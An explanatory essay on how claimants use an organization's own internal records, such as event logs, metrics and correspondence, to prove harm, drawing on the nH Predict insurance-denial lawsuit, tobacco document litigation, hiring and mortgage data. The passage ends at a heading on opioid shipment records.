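# Proving harm from AI systems with the deployer's own internal records

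## What internal records are and how they become evidence

Organizations that run AI systems keep records of what the systems do and what happens to the people affected. Computers make some of these records automatically, such as a log of every request and response, and people write others, such as a study of complaints or an email about a target. When someone says an AI system harmed them, these records are often the best evidence for or against the claim, and the accused organization usually holds almost all of them. A system's *deployer* is the organization that uses it in its own operations or offers it to the public. The *provider* is the organization that developed it, and one company may be both. Courts and regulators tested claims of harm against companies' own files long before AI, most famously those of American cigarette makers.

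### A disputed denial of care

In the spring of 2022, Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, fractured a leg and an ankle. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, according to insurance-industry critic Wendell Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026). Lokken stayed in care at an out-of-pocket cost of $12,000 to $14,000 a month and died a year later, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025).

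Lokken's estate and that of a second patient sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They allege that the company relied on nH Predict, software from its subsidiary naviHealth, to cut off care. The software estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparing the patient with about six million earlier ones. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) puts its error rate at 90%. In a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, UnitedHealth responded that only medical directors make coverage decisions, "not AI".

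A family in this position has the denial, the bills and the opinion of its own doctors, but it cannot tell whether the medical director studied the chart or simply adopted the estimate, or what happened to other patients with the same fracture. Only UnitedHealth can look at every case.

The 90% figure is limited in the same way. As Potter points out, it is the share of *appealed* denials that were reversed, and by the plaintiffs' own account only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If the company issued 100,000 denials and patients appealed at that rate, there would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would have re-examined the other 99,800 denials. The true error rate could be far lower if people appeal when their case is strong, but the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal. The figure lacks a denominator, meaning the total number of cases against which to count the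 harmful ones, and a check on the cases that no one contested. A high reversal rate also does not show that software in particular is to blame. Potter reports that more than 80% of appealed denials in 2023 were reversed across all Medicare Advantage insurers (private companies that run plans under Medicare, the US public insurance for older people).

### Four kinds of record, four things to prove

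An *event log* is an automatic, time-stamped record of what a system received, did and returned. For Lokken, it might contain the patient details entered into nH Predict, the number of days it projected, and the time. *Outcome data* are records of what happened to people after a decision or interaction, such as appeals, injuries and deaths. An *internal metric* is a figure that an organization computes from its own records to run its business, such as a denial rate. Potter describes one at naviHealth, a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the software projected. The remaining kind, *internal research and correspondence*, consists of the studies, slides, minutes and emails in which employees discuss the system.

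Logs, metrics and emails can mislead in different ways. Nobody writes a log entry with a lawsuit in mind, which makes it more credible, but it contains only the fields an engineer chose to store. People choose a metric's numerator and denominator, often for reasons unrelated to harm. An email expressing alarm shows that its author was worried, but the author may have been mistaken.

The kind of record a claimant needs depends on what the claimant has to prove. The event log is usually the best source for showing that an event happened. Showing how often it happened is harder. An internal metric may show this, but an outsider who wants to check the metric needs the logs and outcome data behind it, including those for harmless cases. To show that the organization knew, a claimant can use correspondence, as well as metrics that can be shown to have reached someone in charge.

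Causation, meaning that the system brought about the harm, is the hardest to prove, and no single record establishes it. A log can show that a denial followed an estimate, but not that a medical director working without the software would have approved the care. To show that, the claimant needs a *comparison group* of similar cases handled without the AI system or with a different version of it. The claimant must also prove that the denial caused the patient's decline, which depends on outcome data and medical records.

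Few lawsuits require all of this. In Lokken's case, the judge found that federal law displaced several of the plaintiffs' claims and let only the contract claims proceed. Those depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would decide insurance claims. To show that it broke this promise, records of who made the decision matter more than proof that 19 days was too few.

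### How a claimant obtains the records

In US federal courts, claimants get internal records mainly through *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can make the other hand over relevant records. The claimant has to draft the complaint before discovery begins, using what outsiders can see, which is one reason complaints rely on figures like the 90%. Once discovery opens, the claimant sends requests for documents, which the other side must answer within 30 days, and written questions called interrogatories. A party that objects must give specific reasons and say whether it is withholding anything. If the two sides cannot agree, the claimant can ask a judge to order the other side to hand over the documents.

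The judge then applies Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* reprints. A record must be relevant to a claim or defense, and the request must be proportional to the needs of the case. To decide proportionality, the judge considers the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to information, and whether the burden of producing the records outweighs their likely benefit. The rule's drafters made access to information an explicit factor in 2015 with cases like Lokken's in mind. Their note, in the Federal Judicial Center's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, describes an "information asymmetry" in which an individual plaintiff may have very little information while the other party has vast amounts. They wrote that the burden of discovery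 then falls more heavily on the party with more information, "and properly so".

In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota applied these tests to UnitedHealth in *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The company had to produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. It also had to produce the savings it projected when it bought naviHealth, its AI Review Board's documents on the software, and records on the pay, evaluation and discipline of the staff who recommend how much care a patient gets. Some of the required records go back to 2017. UnitedHealth objected that it had not used the software before July 2019, but Elkins ruled that whether its practices changed then was directly relevant. The judge denied the request for nH Predict's source code, rules and data,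 finding them irrelevant to a contract claim.

Whether a discovery request is proportionate depends on the records' relevance as well as their volume. K&L Gates' *Is AI-Generated Content Discoverable?* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge in the copyright litigation against OpenAI ordered the company to produce millions of anonymized chat logs, which bore on whether its systems reproduce copyrighted text. The same judge refused a demand for some 80,000 entries from the New York Times's internal AI tools. Those entries had little to do with the dispute, and the newspaper said they would take more than 1,300 hours to review.

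Claimants are subject to discovery too. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Evolving Discovery Strategies for the AI Era* (2026), advises defendants to consider asking for plaintiffs' conversations with AI tools where these bear on the case. Discovery is also slow. UnitedHealth won a month's extension, to 29 April 2026, to produce tens of thousands of documents spanning nearly a decade, as John Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. The *Scheduling Order* issued by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota on 1 September 2026 gave the plaintiffs until mid-October, almost three years after they sued, to disclose their expert evidence.

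### Privilege and protective orders

A party can withhold some relevant records. Attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. It protects the communication but not the underlying facts, so a company cannot withhold its denial rate just because it emailed the figure to its lawyer. Rule 26 also protects *work product*, which is material that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect litigation. The other side can still get this material if it shows that it has a substantial need for it and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere, but the judge must protect the lawyers' opinions and theories. A party that withholds a document on either ground must describe it well enough for the opponent to contest the claim.

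Incident reviews of AI systems are hard to classify because their legal status can depend on why they were done. A review that engineers conduct to fix a failure is an ordinary business record. If lawyers commission the same review after someone threatens to sue, a court may well treat it as work product and protect it from discovery. The event logs that the engineers consulted remain open to discovery either way, which is one reason raw logs can be more useful to a claimant than the analysis based on them.

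Under a *protective order*, the claimant's side gets the record, but the judge limits who else may see it. Rule 26 lets judges do this for trade secrets and other commercial information, and they can have documents filed under seal. Such orders make it easier for a judge to compel sensitive material. In the OpenAI litigation, K&L Gates notes, the court responded to privacy objections by having the logs anonymized and restricting access to them. But these limits also mean that a claimant's experts may work with a damaging internal study for years while researchers, journalists and other injured people do not know that it exists.

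### Getting a record admitted

A party that has obtained a document must still get it admitted as evidence before showing it to a jury. The main obstacle is the rule against *hearsay*, which is a statement made outside the current trial or hearing and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts distrust such statements because nobody could cross-examine the person when they made them. The federal rules, set out in the University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)*, provide two broad ways to admit internal records.

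A party's own statements are not hearsay when the opponent offers them. This includes what an employee wrote, while employed by the party, about a matter within the job. If a naviHealth manager emailed staff about the 1% target, the plaintiffs could use the email against the company without first showing that it was reliable. UnitedHealth could not bring in its own reassuring emails this way, because the rule covers only statements offered against the party that made them.

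A company normally relies on the hearsay exception for routine business records when it offers its own files as evidence. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event. The business must have kept the record in the course of regular activity, and making such records must have been its regular practice. A custodian or other qualified witness confirms that these conditions are met, but the opponent can still keep the record out by showing that its source or preparation was untrustworthy. A missing entry can also be evidence. If an insurer always logs a physician's review and one patient's file has no entry, the patient's lawyers may offer its absence to prove that no review took place.

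A complaint database may be a business record, but the customers quoted in it were not working for the business, so their statements need a separate hearsay exception if the claimant offers them as true. No exception is needed if the claimant offers the complaints only to prove that the company received them. The database may therefore be good evidence that the company knew of the harm, even if it is poor evidence of how often the harm occurred.

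The hearsay rule concerns statements by people, so it fits event logs and AI output poorly. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Judge Jesse Furman (2026) considers the rule "likely to be inapplicable" to AI output because no one can cross-examine an AI process, and he treats reliability as the real concern. His committee has drafted a Rule 707, which would require a party offering AI output without an expert witness to meet the tests for expert testimony, such as sufficient data and reliable methods. In June 2026, the committee that oversees his sent the draft back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

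The importance of such a rule to a claim of harm depends on why a party offers the output. Suppose a log entry shows that nH Predict projected a certain number of days for Lokken. If the estate offers the entry to prove that the software produced that number shortly before payment stopped, it doesn't matter whether the number was accurate. But if UnitedHealth offers it to prove that Lokken was ready to go home, its argument depends on the number being accurate.

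### When records are missing

Discovery can only reach records that still exist, so US courts impose a *duty to preserve*. Once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, a potential party must take reasonable steps to keep relevant records, even ones that its systems would normally erase on a schedule. K&L Gates advises companies that this may mean disabling auto-delete settings and exporting chat histories. If a deployer erases its logs after 30 days and the first sign of a dispute comes on day 40, it has generally breached no duty to the court. Some other law may have required it to keep the logs for longer, but according to the 2015 committee note, breaking such a law does not by itself prove a breach of the duty to preserve.

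*Spoliation* is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party should have preserved. For electronic records, Rule 37(e) governs how a federal judge may respond. The judge must first find that the information was lost because the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and that no other source can replace it. If a copy survives on another server, the judge cannot act under the rule.

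If the loss has prejudiced the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". Even these can weaken the case of the party that lost the information, for example by barring it from using a particular piece of evidence or by letting both sides present evidence to the jury about the loss. The most severe measures require a further finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information's use in the litigation. These measures are dismissal of the case, default judgment, and an *adverse inference*, in which a judge or jury concludes that the missing records would have hurt the party that failed to keep them.

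Even gross carelessness in losing a file does not allow a court to infer under Rule 37(e) that the file was unfavorable to the party that lost it. Thomas Allman (2024) describes the required state of mind as "specific intent". The drafters reasoned that a person who destroys a file on purpose probably fears what is in it, while a file lost through neglect might have helped either side. This reasoning is logically sound. The rule overrode earlier decisions that had allowed the inference for negligence, and the claimant must now prove the motives of whoever deleted the log, mostly from the deployer's other internal records. A deployer that never recorded the fact faces no sanction under Rule 37(e), because it has not lost any record.

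### Four conditions for settling a claim

Whether a court will admit a record is a separate question from whether the record can settle a claim of harm. To settle a claim, a record must contain the relevant fact and survive intact, someone independent of the deployer must obtain it, and it must allow a comparison that ties the harm to the system.

A claim can fail before any lawyer is involved if the deployer never recorded the relevant information. If an insurer's log includes the final decision but not the software's estimate, nobody can later check whether reviewers followed the estimate, and a court order cannot recover data that was never stored. Records must also be protected from alteration as well as deletion, since a log that staff can edit without trace is weak evidence for either side.

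Independence matters because a deployer that summarizes its own logs also chooses which interactions to count when calculating a rate of harm. American discovery gives litigants unusually broad access to a company's records. In Germany, France and most other civil-law countries, a litigant generally has to identify particular documents and persuade a judge to order their disclosure, and cannot demand everything a company holds on a subject. But the EU is widening its courts' power to order disclosure in suits over defective products. A European claimant can also use data-protection law to request their own personal data, which may establish what happened to them but not how often such harm occurs. For other records, claimants in civil-law countries depend more on regulators, public inquiries and leaks.

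The comparison is the weakest part of Lokken's case so far. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* observes that the March order, by reaching back to 2017, makes it possible to compare denial rates, staff incentives and policies before and after the software arrived. Elkins cited a Senate investigation's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But the company brought in both together, so the comparison cannot easily separate the effect of the software's estimates from that of new staff and new targets.

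A better comparison may be between denials where naviHealth uses nH Predict and denials where it doesn't. According to a declaration that UnitedHealth filed, naviHealth uses the software for skilled nursing facilities but not for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals. If denials rose just as fast without the software, it would be an unlikely cause of the increase. The plaintiffs requested policies and procedures for the facilities where the software isn't used, but not denial counts. Elkins refused the request because they had offered no evidence that practices at those facilities could be relevant to a contract claim.

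## The tobacco documents, 1953 to 2006

In 1953 Claude Teague, a scientist at the American cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds (RJR), surveyed the published research on tobacco and cancer. *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, 1999) reports that he concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. RJR did not release the survey. The same year, the presidents of five cigarette companies met to plan a response to public concern, and on 4 January 1954 the industry ran "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. According to *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, the industry used the advertisement to claim that nobody had proved that smoking caused lung cancer and that more research was needed,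 and it kept that position for more than forty years.

### Lawsuits without the files

Smokers began suing in the 1950s, and the companies won by disputing causation. In *Lartigue v. R.J. Reynolds*, tried in 1960, a jury found for the industry, and the appeals court agreed that a manufacturer is not an insurer "against the unknowable". Documents like Teague's might not have changed the verdict, though Ciresi and his co-authors, who later represented Minnesota against the industry, believe they surely would have. The trial judge thought the jury had decided that smoking did not cause this particular man's cancer, and a survey of published studies could not have shown that it did.

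The files would have been much stronger evidence that the companies could foresee the danger. In 1958 three British scientists, at least one of them from British American Tobacco (BAT), visited officials and scientists in the US industry. They reported that everyone they met believed smoking caused lung cancer, except for one person, who did not work for a tobacco company.

By the 1980s the companies were arguing that everyone knew the risks and that smokers had chosen freely. Addiction weakened this defense, and the industry knew it. The general counsel of Brown & Williamson, BAT's American affiliate, had written in 1963 that nicotine is addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In 1980 an employee of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, passed on a warning from its lawyers that they could not defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted.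 Juries in the 1980s saw neither document. A judge first compelled the industry to release thousands of pages of confidential files in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*, which went to trial in 1988.

### Privilege and the Haines ruling

In their 1954 advertising campaign, the companies had promised independent research. To carry it out, they funded a body later called the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR), which they advertised as autonomous and committed to publishing its findings. During the Cipollone trial, a CTR scientist mentioned a separate program of "special projects". Company lawyers helped choose and direct this research, partly to find expert witnesses for future lawsuits.

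In *Haines v. Liggett Group*, a suit over another smoker's death, the companies withheld about 1,500 special-projects documents as privileged. The claimant invoked the *crime-fraud exception*, under which privilege does not cover communications a client uses to further a crime or fraud. She had to present evidence that, if believed, would show a fraud, and show that the lawyers' help was closely connected to it. The best evidence may be inside the withheld documents. The Supreme Court had partly solved this problem in 1989 by letting a judge read disputed documents in private once the claimant gives reasonable grounds to think they will reveal a fraud.

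In *Haines v. Liggett Group, Inc*, Judge H. Lee Sarokin (1992) read a selection of the documents and concluded that the companies had used privilege to hide damaging research while advertising their openness. In minutes from 1981, a lawyer explained that a proposed project became a special project of the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR) if CTR's scientific director liked it, and a lawyers' project if he didn't. The lawyer said of one researcher's work, "We did not want it out in the open." Sarokin ordered the release of the passages he quoted and planned a further review of the remaining documents.

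An appeals court vacated Sarokin's ruling seven months later because he had misapplied the law on how a district judge reviews a magistrate judge's decision. It also removed him from the case because his opinion began by suggesting that the industry "may be the king of concealment and disinformation". The claimant's law firm asked to withdraw in 1993, after ten years of tobacco cases, citing the expense. Nobody had yet settled whether the documents were privileged, but anyone could now read the 1981 minutes in Sarokin's published opinion.

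### A leak and the Minnesota suit

In 1994 about 4,000 pages of Brown & Williamson's files became public without any court order. The company had handed over only 1,350 pages in all its earlier litigation. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that represented the company, had taken the 4,000 pages, and a set reached Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The *Journal of the American Medical Association* devoted an issue to them in 1995.

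That August, Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the industry to recover the cost of treating smokers. The companies offered to produce only what they had already produced elsewhere, and many observers thought little else remained to find. Minnesota refused. Philip Morris, which had previously produced about 140,000 pages, eventually produced more than six million, and the BAT group, which had produced none, produced several million. In total, the companies produced about 35 million pages and deposited them in two warehouses open to the claimants, one in Minneapolis for the American companies' documents and one in Guildford, England, for BAT's.

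The claimants had too many pages to read, so they sought the companies' own indexes. Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick calculated that five lawyers, each reading a page a minute for twelve hours a day, five days a week, would need nine years to review nine million pages. At that pace, the final total of 35 million would have taken about 37 years. The industry's lawyers had been cataloguing the files since the 1980s, and RJR put the cost of cataloguing its own at $90 million. The companies first denied having any index covered by the court's order, then claimed that their indexes were work product. The dispute over the indexes lasted 16 months. Fitzpatrick ordered the companies to hand over the objective fields, such as dates, authors, recipients and titles, and to black out the lawyers' own judgments.

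The companies also claimed privilege over more than 230,000 documents. RJR's list described one as a report that a scientist had prepared to help its lawyers give legal advice on "a smoking and health issue". The 1955 report was titled "Lung Cancer – Smoking Studies" and contained no legal advice. The companies' lawyers sorted the documents into categories, and Fitzpatrick later found that they had abused this process. A special master (a lawyer the judge appointed to examine the claims) ruled on each category and recommended releasing about 39,000 documents, some because they had never been privileged and others under the crime-fraud exception. The companies appealed as far as the US Supreme Court, which refused on 6 April 1998 to delay the release.

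American Tobacco never fully complied with a court order to produce its research records, so Fitzpatrick told the jury it could assume that the records the company had failed to produce would have been unfavorable to it. This adverse inference was based on defiance of a court order, which is easier to prove than intent to destroy evidence. The case settled on 8 May 1998, before deliberations began, so the jury never had to decide whether to draw the inference.

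### The public archive

*The "Ultimate Prize" for Big Tobacco* describes how the Minnesota settlement gave the public ten years' access to both depositories, whereas documents produced in discovery usually go back into storage. Later in 1998, the largest cigarette companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, which also required them to publish documents from smoking and health litigation. In 2006, a federal court extended this duty for another 15 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* (2006).

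UCSF opened a permanent online archive in 2002, and the UCSF Library says it holds 14 million documents. The e-cigarette maker Juul's files, released through later lawsuits, had grown to 4.9 million documents by early 2026, according to Glantz's *UCSF makes 60,000 more Juul documents public*. Counts of about 19 million for the whole archive appear to include the Juul files.

Researchers have used the archive to test claims that were not at issue in any lawsuit. Lee and Collin compared BAT's internal sales figures for China with official figures for legal imports and found large gaps that suggested smuggling. But the archive is incomplete because the companies still withhold some documents as privileged or confidential. In 2006 the court refused the government's request to make them publish all the health and safety information in their files. The public can read only the documents that some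 litigant once obtained, and nobody can tell how representative they are of the rest.

### From memo to court finding

The US government sued the companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law aimed at organized crime that also permits civil suits. The government alleged a decades-long conspiracy to deceive the public. Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case without a jury for nine months, with 84 live witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits. In August 2006 she found that the companies had run a scheme to defraud smokers. Fraud requires intent, so she needed evidence that the people who made or approved public statements knew those statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

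The clearest example comes from Philip Morris. In 1969, its head of research, Helmut Wakeham, gave the company's president, Joseph Cullman, information about smoking and pregnancy. In a 1971 television interview, Cullman denied that cigarettes endangered pregnant women or their infants. Kessler found that this contradicted what Wakeham had told him. The D.C. Circuit, which upheld most of her judgment in 2009, cited the episode as direct evidence that a company representative said something he knew was untrue. The evidence is strong because the same man received the information and made the false statement, and both events can be dated.

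The research on "light" cigarettes was harder to connect to one speaker. Smokers who switch to a low-tar brand tend to puff more often, inhale more deeply or cover the ventilation holes with their fingers, so they take in more tar than the advertised figure. According to a 1978 BAT memo, "a majority of habitual smokers compensate" in this way. Yet the companies promoted these brands to people worried about their health. Kessler also had similar research from other companies and the testimony of William Farone, a scientist who spent 18 years at Philip Morris and described efforts there to restrict public acknowledgment of the problem. She found that the companies had falsely presented light cigarettes as less dangerous.

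A letter by William Kloepfer, the Tobacco Institute's head of public relations, is more ambiguous. He warned the Institute's president that the industry's basic position was open to the charge, and perhaps to a finding, that it was making "false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes". On its own, the letter might show only that he was worried about the industry's image. The courts read it alongside the research reports and treated it as a sign that executives did not believe their public claim of an "open question".

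### The companies' reply

In Minnesota, the companies complained that the claimants' lawyers had "cherry-picked" incriminating documents and ignored favorable ones. The worry is reasonable, because a good lawyer with 35 million pages to choose from could probably make an honest company look bad. But the special master noted that the companies did not dispute what the documents contained and produced nothing from their own files to show that the selection was unrepresentative. The companies had the complete files and the best indexes, so they were best placed to find a large body of contrary memos if one existed.

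At trial and on appeal, the companies argued that what scattered employees knew did not amount to corporate intent. They said Kessler had combined different people's knowledge into a "collective intent" without finding that any one of them meant to deceive. The appeals judges also doubted that a court could do this, but they held that her findings about individuals were enough. Most of the statements came from chief executives, vice presidents and heads of research, and Kessler thought it "absurd to believe" that such people did not know the statements were false. The appeals court allowed this inference when company research establishes a fact, employees repeatedly acknowledge it in internal memos and a senior officer then denies it in public, even without proof that the officer read the memos.

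The companies asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. RJR (2010) argued that there was no finding that any individual had said something he believed to be false, which is hard to reconcile with the finding about Cullman. Altria (2010), Philip Morris's parent, described itself as a holding company with fewer than 40 employees and objected that the ruling effectively removed the need to prove intent for each company. That objection is stronger for a small holding company than for a manufacturer with its own laboratories, although the appeals court had pointed to Altria's part in coordinating the industry's public position. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

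### Knowledge and causation

Scientists outside the industry established that smoking causes lung cancer, mainly by comparing smokers with non-smokers. Richard Doll and Bradford Hill published one of the major studies in 1952, and the US Surgeon General endorsed the conclusion for men in 1964. Teague's survey relied on such published work, so the files were mainly useful as evidence of what the companies knew. Critics who compare Meta with the tobacco industry are usually also making a point about what the company knew.

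On some questions the companies had better data than anyone else. The D.C. Circuit noted evidence that for some time they understood compensation by smokers of light cigarettes better than public health scientists or regulators did. Their research on that subject helped to establish the facts about the product as well as what the companies knew.

The government did not have to prove that the deception made anyone ill. Under the fraud statutes, a false statement must concern something important to a reasonable person, but the government does not have to show that a particular customer bought cigarettes because of it. A smoker seeking damages for lung cancer has to prove that smoking caused their own disease, and a memo about smokers in general cannot prove that alone. Even with an enormous record, Kessler found that the government had failed to prove one major allegation, that the companies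 deliberately chose not to sell feasible, less hazardous cigarettes.

The same limit applies to claims about influence. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* uses the archive to trace how companies coordinated what they told a scientific committee, but acknowledges that the documents alone cannot show that the coordination changed the outcome.

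Tobacco claimants also had an advantage that people harmed by an AI system may lack. Epidemiologists could ask people whether they smoked. A patient whose insurer stops paying for care may not know whether software played any part, so outside researchers need the insurer's logs to compare patients whose cases involved the software with those whose cases did not.

### Research never done and records destroyed

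The companies' lawyers understood the danger of putting research in writing. Teague believed that RJR's general counsel had advised collecting and destroying copies of his 1953 survey, according to a memo by the company's outside lawyers that Minnesota obtained. In the mid-1960s, another RJR scientist studying nitrosamines, a group of carcinogens in smoke, was told to leave his results in his laboratory notebooks and not write a final report.

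In 1970, RJR abruptly closed a laboratory where smoke had given animals emphysema, and dismissed 26 scientists. The company cited business reasons, but a BAT memo from the time connects the closure to a "tacit agreement" among the heads of the US companies not to do biological research in-house. The special master found that the companies had not rebutted the evidence of such an agreement. The claimants learned of it only because people at other companies had written about it.

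BAT's lawyers discussed destroying documents at a meeting in 1986. According to the minutes, the chairman did not want the company to appear to have adopted a destruction policy only once litigation became a real possibility. Those present agreed instead on a "spring clean" of loose papers, which could include destroying earlier drafts.

Rolah McCabe, who was 51 and dying of lung cancer, sued BAT's Australian company in Victoria in late 2001. She had started smoking at 12, according to the McCabe Centre's *The McCabe case*. In March 2002 Justice Geoffrey Eames found that the company had destroyed records under a "Document Retention Policy" in order to deny claimants a fair trial, and that its solicitors had helped to subvert discovery. Tobacco Control Laws' *McCabe v. British American Tobacco Australia Services Limited* (2002) summarizes the ruling. Eames struck out the company's defense,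 so McCabe won A$700,000 without having to prove negligence.

The Court of Appeal overturned the judgment that December. It agreed that the company had failed to comply with discovery, but did not think the harm to McCabe's case justified striking out the defense, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *British American Tobacco Australia Services Ltd v. Cowell* (2002). It also held that when a company destroys documents before a suit begins, a court can impose a sanction beyond an adverse inference only if the destruction amounted to contempt or an attempt to pervert the course of justice. This gave companies more freedom to destroy documents than they have under the American duty to preserve, which begins once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable. The court ordered a retrial and told McCabe's family to repay the money, as Chillingworth reports in *The fight goes on*.

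To restore the original judgment, the family would have had to show that a fair trial was impossible without documents that nobody could now read. In October 2003 Australia's High Court refused to hear their appeal because it was not persuaded that they had a good enough chance of showing this, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Cowell v. British American Tobacco Australia Services Ltd* (2003).

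## Records that regulators made companies keep, from hiring data to opioid shipments, 1970 to 2025

The tobacco companies mostly decided what to write down, so a lawyer could protect them by telling a scientist not to finish a report. In some industries, legislatures or agencies have required every company to record certain facts, often before anyone has complained of harm. American employers, mortgage lenders and drug distributors have worked under such rules. Their records can supply the denominator that Gene Lokken's family lacked, but claimants who had one have still lost.

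### Hiring rates by group

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, sex and certain other characteristics. It also covers *disparate impact*, which occurs when a hiring test screens out one group more than others, whatever the employer intended. An employer can defend such a test by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Outsiders can sometimes see whom a company hired, but usually only the company can count the people it rejected. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which direct employers to keep records of how their procedures affect each group.

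The agencies usually apply the *four-fifths rule* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). They compare each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, and generally treat a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose an employer hires 100 of 200 male applicants (50%) and 35 of 100 female applicants (35%). The women's rate is 70% of the men's, so the hiring procedure fails the test.

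The four-fifths rule does not account for the number of applicants. An employer that hires five of ten men and three of ten women fails with a ratio of 60%, but chance could easily produce that gap. An employer that has 10,000 applicants of each sex and hires 50% of the men and 42.5% of the women passes with a ratio of 85%, although the gap is more than ten standard deviations from what chance would predict. Courts therefore treat the rule as a rough guide, and some also look for a gap of at least two standard deviations, according to the National Law Review.

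According to an archived Department of Labor copy, the Guidelines also let the agencies infer adverse impact from an employer's failure to keep data, if the group is underrepresented in the job compared with the relevant labor market. The agencies do not have to prove why the data are missing, unlike a claimant who seeks an adverse inference under Rule 37(e). The underrepresentation requirement protects a disorganized employer whose workforce shows no other sign of a problem.

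The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how to assess adverse impact in AI hiring tools, which are now the subject of several lawsuits. The agency withdrew the document in January 2025. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, then removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations, saying that they encourage race-conscious decisions.

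The Guidelines remained in the federal code after the June opinion, according to Mondaq. The EEOC has sent its proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, the National Law Review reports, but no final rule had appeared by early December. The Justice Department's opinion does not bind courts, and Title VII still provides for disparate-impact claims. But the EEOC is also seeking to end a 60-year-old requirement that tens of thousands of employers report the demographic makeup of their workforces each year, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). If employers stop collecting this data, rejected applicants may still have the right to sue but not the figures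 they need to do so.

### Mortgage applications and the missing variables

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) of 1975 required banks to disclose where they lent. In 1989 Congress also required lenders to report each applicant's race, sex and income, and whether they approved the loan. The new data showed that lenders nationwide denied Black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as white applicants (Boston Fed, 2020). Lenders objected that the data left out credit history, debt and loan size relative to home value, which they said explained the gap. The Boston Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, agreed at the time that the figures alone could not "prove or disprove" unequal treatment.

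For *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, Munnell, Browne and colleagues (1992) asked lenders in the Boston area for 38 further facts from their loan files. The request covered all of the roughly 1,200 conventional mortgage applications that Black and Hispanic people made in 1990, and a random sample of about 3,300 from white applicants. These facts let them estimate whether race still made a difference between applicants with similar finances, jobs and neighborhoods.

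The lenders were partly right, because minority applicants did, on average, have heavier debts, weaker credit histories and larger loans relative to the value of the home. These differences accounted for much of the gap. After Munnell and colleagues controlled for them, the ratio of minority to white denial rates fell from 2.7 to roughly 1.6. They estimated that lenders would deny 17% of minority applicants with the same characteristics as white applicants, compared with 11% of the white applicants.

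How serious that gap looks depends on whether denials or approvals are counted. The four-fifths rule compares success rates, which here would be approval rates of 83% and 89%. Their ratio is 93%, which would pass easily. Even the original gap would only just fail, at about 79%. A deployer that picks its own metric for an AI system can make a disparity look large or small in the same way.

Critics charged that the study still omitted relevant variables, used the wrong statistical model and contained data errors. They also said it ignored foreclosures, arguing that if lenders held minority applicants to a higher standard, those who got loans should have defaulted less often than white borrowers. That does not follow, because a group's average default rate depends on all its borrowers, including the many who were never close to being refused. The complaint about omitted variables is harder to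 answer completely, since a critic can always propose another one. But to explain the remaining gap, a new variable would have to affect lenders' decisions and also differ by race among applicants who already matched on the others. Browne found in *Mortgage Lending in Boston? A Response to the Critics* that race still affected an applicant's chances after adjustments for some of the strongest objections.

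Even if that estimate is right, it describes Boston's lenders as a group and does not identify which banks discriminated or which families lost a house as a result. Regulators later added several of the missing facts to the data lenders must report. Since 2018, most lenders have had to include credit scores and debt-to-income ratios, although the published version omits the scores.

### A record of every opioid shipment

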